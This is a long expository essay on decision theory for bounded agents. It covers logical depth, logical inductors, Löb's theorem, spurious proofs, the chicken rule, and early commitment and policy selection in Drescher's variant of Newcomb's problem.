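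Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues developed a third measure, based on the kind of reasoning a conclusion requires rather than the number of steps. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) distinguishes actual information, which an agent possesses and can use, from virtual information, which the agent temporarily assumes without possessing it. A conclusion is at depth 0 if the agent can reach it from actual information alone. It is at depth 1 if the agent has to reach it twice, once supposing that some sentence is true and once supposing that it is false. Greater depths allow suppositions within suppositions.

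The agent's reasoning about what would happen if it computed the answer gives an example of each. Suppose it has these premises:

1. I run the program.
2. If I run the program, I learn the predictor's answer.
3. If the answer is "one box", I take both boxes.
4. If the answer is not "one box", I take both boxes.

"I learn the predictor's answer" is at depth 0, because it follows from the first two premises by modus ponens. "I take both boxes" is at depth 1. The agent has no information about whether the answer is "one box", so it can't apply either conditional directly. It has to suppose that the answer is "one box" and conclude that it takes both boxes, then suppose the opposite and reach the same conclusion.

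People often miss inferences of this kind. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) discusses a puzzle due to Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people answer wrongly, mostly by saying that one cannot tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. The derivation takes only a few steps, but it requires supposing something about Anne that nothing in the puzzle suggests.

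A long deduction can therefore be shallower than a short one. D'Agostino doesn't discuss running programs, but on his definitions, running one on a known input requires no suppositions, because each state of the machine determines the next. If the agent's premises describe the machine fully, the program's output is at depth 0 even when the run takes a billion steps. The agent's reason for abstaining is at depth 1, because it takes an argument by cases to show that the agent would take both boxes whatever the answer. An agent restricted to depth 0 could run the predictor but couldn't work out the reason for abstaining by itself.

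D'Agostino counts depth-0 conclusions as information the agent actually possesses, because there is a practical procedure for extracting them. By that standard, an agent that holds a runnable copy of the predictor's program already possesses the answer. He also notes that agents may overlook easy consequences of their assumptions and that extracting even these uses resources, but he sets both points aside. An agent can abstain from a depth-0 conclusion only because possessing information is different from extracting it.

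The depth measure also affects how to represent the agent's uncertainty. Ordinary probability makes the probabilities of "one box" and "not one box" add up to 1, so an agent with no information about the answer must still divide its confidence between them. Baldi and Hosni instead use a series of belief functions whose values for the two need not add up to 1, and which approach ordinary probabilities as the permitted depth increases. Such a function can distinguish having no information from having evidence that the chances are even. But to prefer one box, the abstaining agent also needs to know how likely a full box is given each choice, and it has to get those figures from the predictor's record.

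### What a competent reasoner must believe

Bjerring and Skipper show that requiring a rational agent to believe every trivial consequence of its beliefs is too strong for any agent that isn't logically omniscient. If this requirement held, abstaining would be irrational whenever the predictor's answer was close enough. But every long derivation consists of short, trivial steps. An agent that met the requirement and believed the premises would believe the result of the first step. That result would then be one of its beliefs, so it would also believe the result of the next step, and so on to the end. It would therefore believe every consequence of its beliefs, however remote.

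So every limited reasoner fails to believe some trivial consequence of what it believes. The philosopher Mark Jago calls these failures epistemic oversights and finds them bizarre but unavoidable. To avoid describing ordinary people as incompetent, he proposes that it is never determinate that an agent fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what it knows, and that nobody can rationally assert such a failure. This would cause trouble for an abstaining agent with a simple predictor, because the agent says that it could easily derive one of two answers but has not, which is very close to the kind of statement Jago rules out.

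Bjerring and Skipper reject Jago's proposal and explain competence as an ability. A competent agent can immediately infer a trivial consequence of its beliefs and say yes when asked whether it is true, even if it didn't already believe it. They write ⟨*n*⟩B*s* for "the agent believes *s* after some *n* steps of reasoning". If *s* follows from an agent's beliefs within *n* steps, then ⟨*n*⟩B*s* is true of the agent even when B*s* is false. The steps add up, so an agent that can come to believe *p* after one step and "if *p* then *q*" after two can come to believe *q* after four, because it needs one more step to combine them.

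On this account, an agent that doesn't derive the predictor's answer is still able to derive it, and is therefore not incompetent. In the formal model, the agent can always leave the answer underived, because performing no inference counts as one of the courses of reasoning open to it, however large *n* is.

But Bjerring and Skipper also say that a question *primes* a competent agent to make the inference. The abstaining agent can't avoid the question, because it has to consider whether to work out the answer. Their model represents the agent's belief states before and after an inference, but not what keeps the agent from making the inference once the question has come up. An agent can stop at any step of a long inference, but if the inference takes only one step, hearing the question and answering it may be the same event.

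Francesco Berto and Jago object that the step-based model describes only what agents *can* infer, not what they *should* infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory probably shouldn't require particular inferences. An agent that made every inference within its reach would, in a phrase they take from Gilbert Harman, be "cluttering its mind with trivialities", much as someone who collected every available piece of evidence would end up with a pile of junk. The comparison with gathering evidence supports the abstaining agent, because it implies that one may have practical reasons to make an inference or not. But Harman's reason doesn't apply here, because the predictor's answer is far from trivial to an agent with $1 million at stake. The agent avoids the answer because knowing it would change the agent's choice.

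### How a nearby fact leaks in

Step-based models treat an inference as something the agent does or doesn't do. A logical inductor gives the agent less control, because its traders make the inferences and its prices reflect what they find. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a variant called a universal inductor, which receives no proofs. Its prices form a probability distribution at every stage, and it receives information by being conditioned on sentences. If it is conditioned on enough of the opening binary digits of a mathematical constant and has run for long enough, it will assign a high probability to the true value of a much later digit that it hasn't been given.

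The essay applies this to the game described earlier, in which the agent earns $2 on a 1 if it would be willing to pay $1 on a 0. Here the bit is a distant digit of the constant. If the digit is 1, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were 0. To do that, it needs a version of the agent for which only this digit is different, and the essay argues that no such version exists.

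The traders reach the digit in many ways. Some compute it by well-known methods, and others by methods that nobody has invented yet. Some calculate with encrypted numbers, and some estimate the digit by random sampling. Others constantly check their own work and return an error if anyone has altered a bit. A group of traders can also encode the digits in the price of a statement that hardly anyone else trades, and another trader can read them there. To make all these traders agree on a false digit, the predictor would have to falsify the mathematics each of them uses, then whatever that mathematics is connected to, and eventually all of mathematics.

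A predictor could instead change only the most obvious calculations of the digit. The essay describes two inductors facing such a predictor when the true digit is 1. In one, most of the money belongs to traders that compute the digit in a disguised way. They still find a 1 in the predictor's imagined world, so the agent realises the situation isn't real and agrees to pay, which costs it nothing. In the other, the traders use obvious methods, and the predictor's changes make them find a 0, so the agent refuses to pay. Only the agent with the disguised traders gets the reward, although both know the same digit. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because the reward depends on how the agent thinks rather than on what it does.

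The essay is about giving an agent the wrong digit, whereas an abstaining agent wants to have no digit. Abstaining is easier in one respect, because nobody has to construct a consistent falsehood, but the same connections make it difficult. An agent that forbids itself to multiply 17 by 23 can still notice that the last digits multiply to 21, so the product ends in 1 and is odd. It can also rewrite the product as 20² − 3², which is 400 − 9, or recall that two odd numbers always have an odd product. To be really uncertain whether the product is odd, the agent would have to doubt some step in each of these arguments, and it needs those steps for other purposes.

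Similarly, an inductor gains little by erasing its price for "the predictor's answer is 'one box'". As long as it has a price for "the opaque box is full", a trader that uses the relation between the two statements can profit by restoring the missing price. Going back to early prices avoids this, but it also erases everything else the inductor has learned since.

The way an inductor is built also suggests why it prices some short statements accurately early on. The standard construction brings in traders one at a time and gives later ones less money. If it lists them by the length of their programs, the simplest come first and have the most to bet with. Each trader also has limited time each day and can bet only on statements it has time to write out. A short statement that a simple method can settle will therefore attract informed bets early. Being short is not enough, since Goldbach's conjecture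 takes one line to state and no simple method is known to settle it. But Drescher's predictor has little computing power, so its answer is likely to have a fairly short derivation as well.

### Short derivations and many derivations

The length of the shortest derivation and the number of separate derivations therefore both affect whether an agent can stay ignorant. Which matters more depends on how the agent might come to learn the answer.

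The length of a derivation matters more if the danger is that the agent will stumble on the answer while thinking about something else. Suppose each step has an independent 50% chance of coming up in the agent's other reasoning. The agent will then complete a ten-step derivation about once in 1,000 times and a 20-step derivation about once in a million. A thousand separate 20-step derivations would together carry about the same risk as one ten-step derivation.

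An agent that knows of only one derivation can deliberately abstain by refusing to take any one of the steps, however long the derivation is. If there are many derivations, it has to block all of them, including those it doesn't recognise. The relevant number is the smallest number of steps the agent would have to rule out to block every derivation, since padding a single proof with useless steps can produce any number of derivations. In the multiplication example, the agent could rule out the final step, *q* → *o*, and so never conclude "one box". But it would still know that the product was odd, and it would have to avoid noticing what that meant.

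Several routes can together lead an evidential agent to take both boxes even when none of them yields a proof. As calculated earlier, a single hint that is right 95% of the time won't do this, but several such hints can if their errors are independent and they all indicate a full box.

| Hints that the box is full | Chance of a full box if it takes both | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
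|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| **One** | 16.1% | $999,469 | $162,017 |
| **Two** | 78.5% | $999,972 | $785,783 |
| **Three** | 98.6% | $999,999 | $986,772 |
| **Four** | 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,241 |

After three hints the agent still prefers one box by about $13,000, but after four it takes both. If the hints were right only 60% of the time, it would need 29 that agree. A trader that estimates the answer by sampling provides such a hint, and an inductor combines all its traders' estimates into a single price. The table assumes that hints are independent, and traders come closer to this when they use quite different methods. Traders that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so four of them may be little more informative than one.

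Some routes to the fact may still be harmless. For example, if the agent infers from its own plan that a box is full, that inference no longer holds once the agent reconsiders the plan. A route gives the agent a reason to take both boxes only if it would lead to the same answer whichever boxes the agent was about to take. Running the program is one such route, and so is any disguised version of the same calculation.

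For an agent that can control its inferences, the number of routes to a fact is a bigger obstacle to staying ignorant than the length of the shortest one, unless that route is so short that considering the question already answers it. A logical inductor has a trader for every efficient method, so the number of routes is effectively unlimited and blocking them one by one is hopeless. The length of the shortest derivation then determines only how long the agent stays ignorant and whether it can choose before the prices reveal the answer.

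## Choosing before one's own code gives the answer away

An agent that can't put off deriving the predictor's answer forever might still choose before deriving it. The timing is hard to get right because the answer depends on the agent's own code. The predictor works out what the agent will do, so an agent that trusts the predictor and derives the answer "one box" has also derived that it will take one box. Even without a predictor, an agent that proves too early what it will choose can choose badly.

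### Self-fulfilling proofs

Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a simple agent that chooses by searching for proofs. The agent is a program inside a larger program, the world, which calls the agent to get its act and returns a payoff. The agent has the code of both programs and looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if I take this act, I get this payoff". It then performs the act with the highest payoff it found. In Newcomb's problem it easily proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, because both statements follow from the world's code whatever the agent's code is.

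The agent will take only one of the acts, so its suppositions about the others are false, and a false supposition implies any payoff. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem because it chooses the act with the highest payoff it can derive. If it could derive a contradiction from supposing some act, it could also derive an enormous payoff for that act. It would then perform the act, even though its axioms implied that it wouldn't. As a commenter on the post worked out, the agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the agent can't prove from the axioms themselves.

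Other designs have no such protection. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either $5 or $10. Suppose it somehow proves that it will take the $5. Then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because its condition is false. The agent compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5, which makes the original proof correct.

Löb's theorem supplies such a proof. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S*. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses the theorem to derive the bad choice roughly as follows.

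1. The agent proves from the world's code that taking the $5 pays $5.
2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. Then there is also a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and so a proof that taking the $10 would pay nothing.
3. If the agent finds this last proof before the one that gives the $10 its true value, it takes the $5.
4. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes the $5.
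5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $5.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the supposition in the second step. The weak point is the third step, which the agent can carry out only if it knows a good deal about the order in which it searches for proofs. If the agent could always carry out this step, it could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and its axioms would be inconsistent.

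Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so one can't dismiss the problem as a side effect of unlimited proof search.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, built an agent that fails in this way. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The first act pays $5 and the second pays $10. The search program looks for a proof of only one statement, that the first act pays $5 and that the agent gets at most $5 if it does anything else. If a proof exists, the program finds it and the agent takes the first act, which makes the statement true because the agent does nothing else. The axioms can prove all of this, so by Löb's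 theorem they prove the statement, and the agent takes $5. Nesov commented that the search program differs from a normal one only in leaving out the natural arguments.

A designer could build such a searcher by accident. Suppose the world's program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that the second act is better has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. A search that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

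An agent that reasons with probabilities faces the same danger. In an example from the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, one act yields 1,000 and the other yields 5. An agent is 99% confident that the first would yield 1 and that the second would yield 5, so it takes the second. Both beliefs turn out to be true, the first because the agent never performed the act, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that they led the agent to get 995 less than it could have.

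The box problem has the same structure. If an agent proves that it will take both boxes, it can prove that taking one would pay nothing, which gives it a reason to take both.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy is to have the agent perform any act it proves it will not perform. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) makes this the first step of an algorithm and calls it playing chicken with the universe. The agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement can be proved from the agent's axioms.

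1. If the axioms prove that the agent doesn't take some act, it takes that act.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each act.
3. It takes the act with the highest payoff.

When there are only two acts, proving that the agent takes one is the same as proving that it doesn't take the other. The agent therefore does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do.

If the axioms proved that the agent doesn't take one box, the oracle would report this, and the agent would take one box. The axioms would then have proved something false, which sound axioms never do. So there is no such proof, and the agent never has to carry out its threat.

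The spurious payoffs disappear for the same reason. Suppose the axioms proved that one-boxing pays $42. They also prove, from the world's code alone, that it pays $1,000,000. Since it can't pay both, the axioms would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, which the first step has ruled out. The search can therefore find only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box. The agent can't establish this in advance, because it depends on the soundness of its axioms.

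This is an old trick in the theory of computation. If a universal predictor could tell whether any program would eventually halt, a program could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so no such predictor can exist. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this move a diagonal step and points out that an agent can also use it against more limited predictors, including its own ability to make inferences.

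An agent with the chicken rule first searches as thoroughly as it can for a proof of its own choice. Because it would contradict any such proof by acting differently, no such proof exists, and the agent needs no self-control to avoid finding one. If an agent instead only decides not to look, the proof still exists and the agent could come across it at any time.

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. He adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. He nevertheless proves that simple agents of one type have no other way to be sure of the best result. For each act, these agents go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, which they know, and record the first one they can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that tries $5 first for taking the five and $0 first for taking the ten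 will take the five, by Löb's theorem. Only an order that starts with the highest possible payoff for every act guarantees a good choice in all such problems. If an agent with that order could prove that it doesn't take some act, it would record the highest payoff for that act and take it, so it plays chicken without a separate rule.

The agents in the two pairings of axiom systems from *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* do the same by looking for the highest payoff first. This protects them from spurious proofs about their own acts, but one of them still loses to the predictor because its proof that the box is empty is genuine.

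Commenters have proposed other remedies for spurious proofs. One is to give the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no act is impossible. Slepnev objected that the agent and the predictor's model of it would need the same random draw. If they draw separately, the agent's random acts are unrelated to what the predictor expected, so the agent expects the same contents in the box whichever act it considers. It then reasons like a causal decision theorist and takes both boxes. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* suggests that an agent model itself as if it were another agent, so that it can use its existing methods for predicting others.

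### Doing without an oracle

No real agent has an oracle, and without one the chicken rule can't protect the agent forever. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* explains that an agent that halts runs for finitely many steps, so any decent proof system will eventually simulate the run and prove what the agent does. The agent has to choose before it finds that proof.

In Nesov's finite version of the rule, the agent goes through proofs in order of length. Suppose the natural proofs, those that give each act its true payoff, have at most *L* lines. Then the agent will choose by the time it has gone through all proofs of up to *L* lines, so it needs protection only until then.

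The chicken rule has to cover longer proofs than that. If *L* is 100, a spurious proof of at most 100 lines could exist alongside the natural one, and together they would prove in a little over 200 lines that the agent doesn't take the act. So before weighing payoffs, the agent checks every proof of up to, say, 210 lines. If any of them proves something about its own choice, it does the opposite. If its axioms are sound, it finds no such proof, which guarantees that no spurious proof of 100 lines or fewer exists.

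One commenter pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so extending the check could lengthen the natural proofs and require a still longer check. Nesov accepted that this could happen, though not in his example. The designer needs an upper limit on *L* that holds for any length of check.

### Acting on an early reason

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving its own choice too soon. In Drescher's problem, the agent must also avoid learning the predictor's answer too soon, and Nesov extends the method to cover this. His predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box and answers "two boxes" if it fails. If the predictor is sound, it never wrongly answers "one box". The agent can therefore adopt the rule of taking both boxes if it finds within its first *M* steps that the answer is "one box". Finding this would mean the predictor had proved a falsehood,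 so the agent can't find it within *M* steps.

An evidential agent would take both boxes on learning this answer anyway. In the original problem, that disposition harms the agent because it applies at every stage of the agent's reasoning and the predictor can never prove that the agent takes one box. Nesov's agent has the same disposition but chooses soon after the first *M* steps, so the disposition never affects its choice.

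The agent still needs a reason to take one box. The conditional statement "if I take one box, the answer is 'one box'" is enough, and it remains provable under the rule. Nesov compares this with a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player in that game shouldn't be able to prove that it will cooperate, but should be able to prove that if it cooperates, the other will too.

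Wei Dai doubted that the plan could work, because if the predictor answers "one box", there is a proof of this about as long as the predictor's run, and an agent that goes through all proofs up to that length must find it. Nesov replied that the agent acts before it reaches that proof. It finds early on that taking one box would lead the predictor to foresee one-boxing, and it acts on that after using only a small part of its computing power. The short deliberation also lets a weak predictor follow it.

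On this account, the agent acts because it has a sufficient reason to. It never refuses to simulate the predictor, since it has no policy about the simulation and needn't have considered it. Its reason for acting doesn't involve the danger of knowing too much, so it can't extract the answer from that reason the way an abstaining agent can from its reason for abstaining. After choosing, it may well infer that the box is full, but by then the inference can do no harm.

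Acting early also helps the agent in the losing pairing, which loses because it searches long enough to simulate the predictor. If it stops after a search much shorter than the predictor's, it can reason that if it takes one box, its run will be short, so the predictor will find a proof that it takes one box and will fill the box. The agent only needs to know that the predictor's axioms are strong enough to check a short run; it doesn't need to trust them. An agent capable of a long search can therefore behave like one with a short search, provided something makes it stop.

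Nesov's account is a sketch. His list of open problems starts with formalising it and proving that the agent and the predictor both arrive at "one box". Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable to itself. Nesov suggested that it might do this for facts in general, as long as it could still predict them given each of its possible acts. He thought this might be what it means to control an event.

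### A timeline

Suppose the agent makes its choice at step 500 of its reasoning. The predictor can run for 10,000 steps, and the agent would need as many to simulate it. These steps measure computation, not clock time, because the predictor has finished and left before the agent starts.

The predictor runs the agent's code, reaches step 500, sees the agent take one box, and fills the opaque box. The agent later reaches step 500 itself and takes that box. It could have finished the simulation, but it chose with 9,500 steps left.

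Two conditions have to hold for this to work. Let *c* be the step at which the agent chooses, *B* the number of steps the predictor can run, and *d* the step at which the agent's earliest derivation of the answer ends. If the predictor needs *k* steps to reproduce one of the agent's, then:

*kc* ≤ *B* (the choice comes early enough for the predictor to see it)

*c* < *d* (the choice comes before the agent has the answer)

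If the agent chooses at step 500, the first condition holds as long as *k* is at most 20. The following cases show that the conditions are independent. In each case, *k* is 1, the predictor answers "two boxes" if it runs out of steps, and the agent takes one box unless it has derived the answer.

| Agent is due to choose at step | Agent derives the answer at step | Can the predictor see the choice? | Result |
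|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 10,000 | Yes | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| **500** | 200 | Yes | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |
| **12,000** | 10,000 | No | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |
| **12,000** | 20,000 | No | Takes one box, gets nothing |

The agent in the last row remains ignorant but gains nothing from it, because it chooses too late for the predictor to see. So an agent can't protect itself just by being slow to reach the answer.

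Fully simulating the predictor can't make the second condition fail if the predictor works by running the agent up to its choice at step *c*. Such a predictor needs at least *c* steps. If the agent starts the simulation at step *s* and can't skip anything, the simulation ends at step *s* + *c* or later, after the agent has chosen. If *c* is 500, the agent would have to simulate at least 500 of the predictor's steps in fewer than 500 of its own to have the answer in time.

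If the agent instead puts off its choice until the predictor's simulation ends, each waits for the other, because the simulation can't finish until the agent has chosen. After 10,000 steps the predictor stops and answers "two boxes". The agent discovers this shortly afterwards and takes both.

The timeline requires steps of computation to have an order. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* finds the same winning and losing cases for parties that consult oracles instead of searching for proofs. An oracle answers immediately, however long the proof is, so in this setting an agent can't win by choosing before a long proof is complete.

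### The order of search

The threat to an early choice is therefore a shortcut, such as an abstract argument of 200 steps that lets the agent deduce the predictor's answer. The agent could probably use such an argument with Drescher's predictor.

One such argument might be: "The predictor can follow agents like me, and agents like me soon find a good reason to take one box and act on it, so the answer is 'one box'." If the agent would respond to this conclusion by taking both boxes, then the premise about how agents like it act is false, and a sound reasoner won't prove it.

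An argument for the other answer is more dangerous: "I will have the answer before I choose, and then I will take both boxes whatever it is. The predictor can foresee this, so the answer is 'two boxes'." Any agent that completes this argument has the answer by step 200, which makes the first premise true. The proof is self-fulfilling, like the one in the five-and-ten problem. The chicken rule can block it, because the proof relies on a claim about the agent's own choice. If the agent would take one box on proving that it takes both, the argument's second claim is false. But the rule has to cover enough steps to include the whole argument. Nesov's additional rule doesn't help, since it applies only to proofs that the answer is "one box".

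Without a chicken rule, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers arguments. Searching from shortest to longest fails because the agent reaches the 200-step argument before the 500-step reason for taking one box. Finishing the search for the highest payoff before trying the next highest also fails, as it did in the losing pairing, because that search includes the simulation.

The agent should first look for what would follow from each of its acts, and only later consider claims about the predictor's answer that don't depend on the act. It should stop once it has a payoff for every act, even though a longer search might find a higher one. In this order, it finds at step 500 that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and it has no further question to pursue.

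Specifying such an order in general is difficult. Slepnev wrote in the comments on his 2011 post that tampering with the formal system can make some proofs longer than others, so any demonstration that the agent behaves well must rely on details of the order in which it lists proofs. He knew of no formal way to discuss those details. An order that works for the boxes could fail on a different description of the same problem.

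### When the agent needs the simulation anyway

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for Drescher's problem that depends on the same timing. The agent chooses the output with the highest expected utility at a stage early enough for the predictor to simulate. Mennen meant it as the simplest solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, and didn't claim it was final or fully general.

Two objections in the comments concern agents that need the simulation for some other purpose. In the first, "simulation-output", the agent must include a correct simulation of the predictor in its output. It can't finish its output at step 500, because the simulation takes 10,000 steps. If it waits until the end to choose everything together, it already has the answer, and its choice comes too late for the predictor to see.

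Mennen replied that the algorithm would need modifying, but this didn't alarm him. Early on, the agent would look for ways to divide its output into parts and consider choosing each part separately. It could then settle on one box at step 500 and fill in the simulation later. It would need a heuristic for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each.

He then noticed that, to evaluate this plan, the agent may have to prove that it will later output the correct simulation, and agents have trouble proving that their own future reasoning is reliable. He suggested giving the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about than the whole agent, so that the agent could trust the subroutine without proving anything general about itself.

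In the second objection, "simulation-as-key", the agent needs the result of the simulation to do something else. Suppose one of two unmarked buttons takes one box and the other takes both, and a code computed from the predictor's run reveals which is which. The agent can't split its output into an early choice and a later simulation, because it doesn't know which button to press until it has run the simulation. Mennen admitted he had no good answer to this objection.

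The objection shows that acting early has a limit. At step 500, the agent with the buttons can only choose a rule, such as "press whichever button takes one box". It must then follow that rule when it can see the predictor's answer, and whether it does so no longer depends on timing.

### Learning to decide early

A designer has to give an agent the habit of acting on the first sufficient reason. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who work on the mathematical theory of agents, discussed whether an agent could learn the habit instead. They began with a version of the boxes problem played over many rounds, in which the predictor improves by watching the agent.

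Kosoy held that an agent that cares little about the future should take both boxes there, because its first-round gain outweighs everything later. The agent would have to value the future very little for this to hold. Suppose the predictor first predicts "two boxes" and then always predicts the agent's previous act. An agent that always takes one box gets nothing in the first round and $1,000,000 in every later round, while an agent that always takes both gets $1,000 in every round. If a dollar in the next round is worth *δ* dollars now, always taking one box is better whenever *δ* is above 0.001.

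Demski thought the problem had little to do with impatience. Suppose the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round, and the predictor, though much weaker, is likely to be right from the start. A one-boxing agent would then do better in the first round. Kosoy doubted that these assumptions were compatible, since an agent that powerful could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted. Demski agreed that it could, but said it had no motive to do so, and the predictor would therefore have no reason to expect it.

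He proposed that, because deliberation takes time, an agent can choose partway through it. If the agent spends all its time refining probabilities and decides only at the end, it can't one-box in a way that a slower predictor can foresee. But it could commit early and keep refining its probabilities afterwards. A predictor that is something like a logical inductor can see the early part of the agent's deliberation, even though it runs much more slowly than the agent.

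The agent would also have to learn that committing early is a good idea. Demski imagined it spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly drawn problems, each with the code of everyone involved, and trying to do as well as it can in each one separately. It could notice that deciding early gives better results in some kinds of problem, and apply this to its actual problem. If it noticed too late, its best option would probably be to take both boxes. Practice uses up steps, so it has to end while the predictor can still follow the agent's reasoning.

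Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and proposed a way to implement it with an agent that learns over many rounds. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that needs more computation than the predictor can do. Otherwise the predictor may predict the agent's choice incorrectly, for instance by assuming that it will take both boxes.

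Such an agent can learn a partial hypothesis that if it runs no programs that need a lot of computation and takes one box, the box will be full. This hypothesis guarantees it $1,000,000 a round. If there is no way to exploit the predictor, the agent can't do better, so it learns to take one box. It could also learn a second hypothesis that describes exactly how the predictor's answer depends on the agent's internal state. Kosoy argued that this wouldn't change the outcome, because the second hypothesis doesn't predict what that state will be. It therefore guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes, and the agent keeps following the first hypothesis.

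Kosoy's agent learns from its results in earlier rounds to avoid heavy computation, so it can see why it should do so without thinking about the present answer. But it needs many rounds to learn this, and it must care enough about later rounds for learning to be worthwhile. An agent that meets the predictor only once would have to rely on practice problems like Demski's.

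## Fixing the response first and computing afterwards

The agent with the unmarked buttons must keep to a rule it adopted early, even once it knows what is in the box. With the ordinary boxes, an agent that can do this can first decide how to respond to the answer, then work the answer out and respond as it decided. If this plan works, the agent doesn't need to stay ignorant.

### The four possible responses

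With two possible answers and two possible acts, an agent has four ways to respond. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an essay on a closely related puzzle, calls the corresponding agents one-boxers, two-boxers, conformists and rebels.

| Response | Payoff if the box is full | Payoff if the box is empty | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always take one box (one-boxer)** | $1,000,000 | $0 | "One box" |
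| **Always take both (two-boxer)** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | "Two boxes" |
| **Take one if full, both if empty (conformist)** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| **Take both if full, one if empty (rebel)** | $1,001,000 | $0 | Neither |

A predictor that is never wrong can only give an answer that comes true, so the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. The conformist might get either sum, and no prediction about the rebel can be correct.

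The conformist's payoff depends on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor can search proofs of any length and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. If there is such a proof, the box is full and the conformist takes one box. So if "the agent takes one box" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The conformist gets the million. But if the predictor fills the box *unless* it finds a proof that the agent takes both, the same argument shows that the agent takes both, and the conformist gets $1,000. An agent that applied Gauthier's test after computing would be a conformist, so its payoff would also depend on which rule the predictor uses.

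A predictor can handle rebels, agents that act against any prediction they see, by predicting only how they would respond to one particular observation. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines it, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put in the million if and only if it predicted that the agent would take one box on seeing the million there. Every agent, including a rebel, either would or would not do so. The predictor could instead predict what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, but then different agents would get the million.

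| Response | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxer** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Two-boxer** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Conformist** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Rebel** | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel does best if the predictor asks only about an empty box. But an agent that thinks the two questions equally likely expects $500,500 from being either a rebel or a conformist, and $1,000,000 from always taking one box. Unless the agent knows exactly how the predictor works, always taking one box is the response to fix in advance.

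### Policy selection

The agent still has to work out this response by its own reasoning, before the answer can influence it. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a way to do this with a logical inductor, the betting market over logical statements introduced earlier. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that an inductor assigns probabilities even to the outputs of long computations and to its own probabilities. An inductor that has run only briefly can therefore estimate how well a program would do with access to the inductor's later probabilities.

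Policy selection works as follows.

1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It considers a list of programs, each of which takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate the payoff from adopting each program, and adopts the one with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the same inductor for much longer.
5. It gives the later prices to the program it adopted and performs the act the program returns.

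The programs can be very simple, because most of the computation happens in the longer run. One program uses the later prices to compare the two acts and picks the better one. Another takes one box whatever the prices are. To choose between these programs, the agent only needs to estimate what it would earn by letting each one pick the act, and it can do this without foreseeing the later prices.

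In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor also runs an inductor. Suppose the agent's short run takes 100 steps, the predictor's run takes 10,000, and the agent's long run takes a million. By the end of the long run, the agent can see exactly what the predictor did. But the predictor had time to follow the agent's short run to its end and see which program the agent adopted. If that program always takes one box, the predictor expects that and fills the opaque box. If the program compares the acts by the later prices, those prices will already reflect the predictor's answer, so the program will take both boxes, and the predictor will leave the opaque box empty. At step 100, the agent is therefore choosing between a program that earns $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000.

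The best program varies slightly with the predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can adopt a program that takes one box just over 95% of the time and receive almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so the best program always takes one box.

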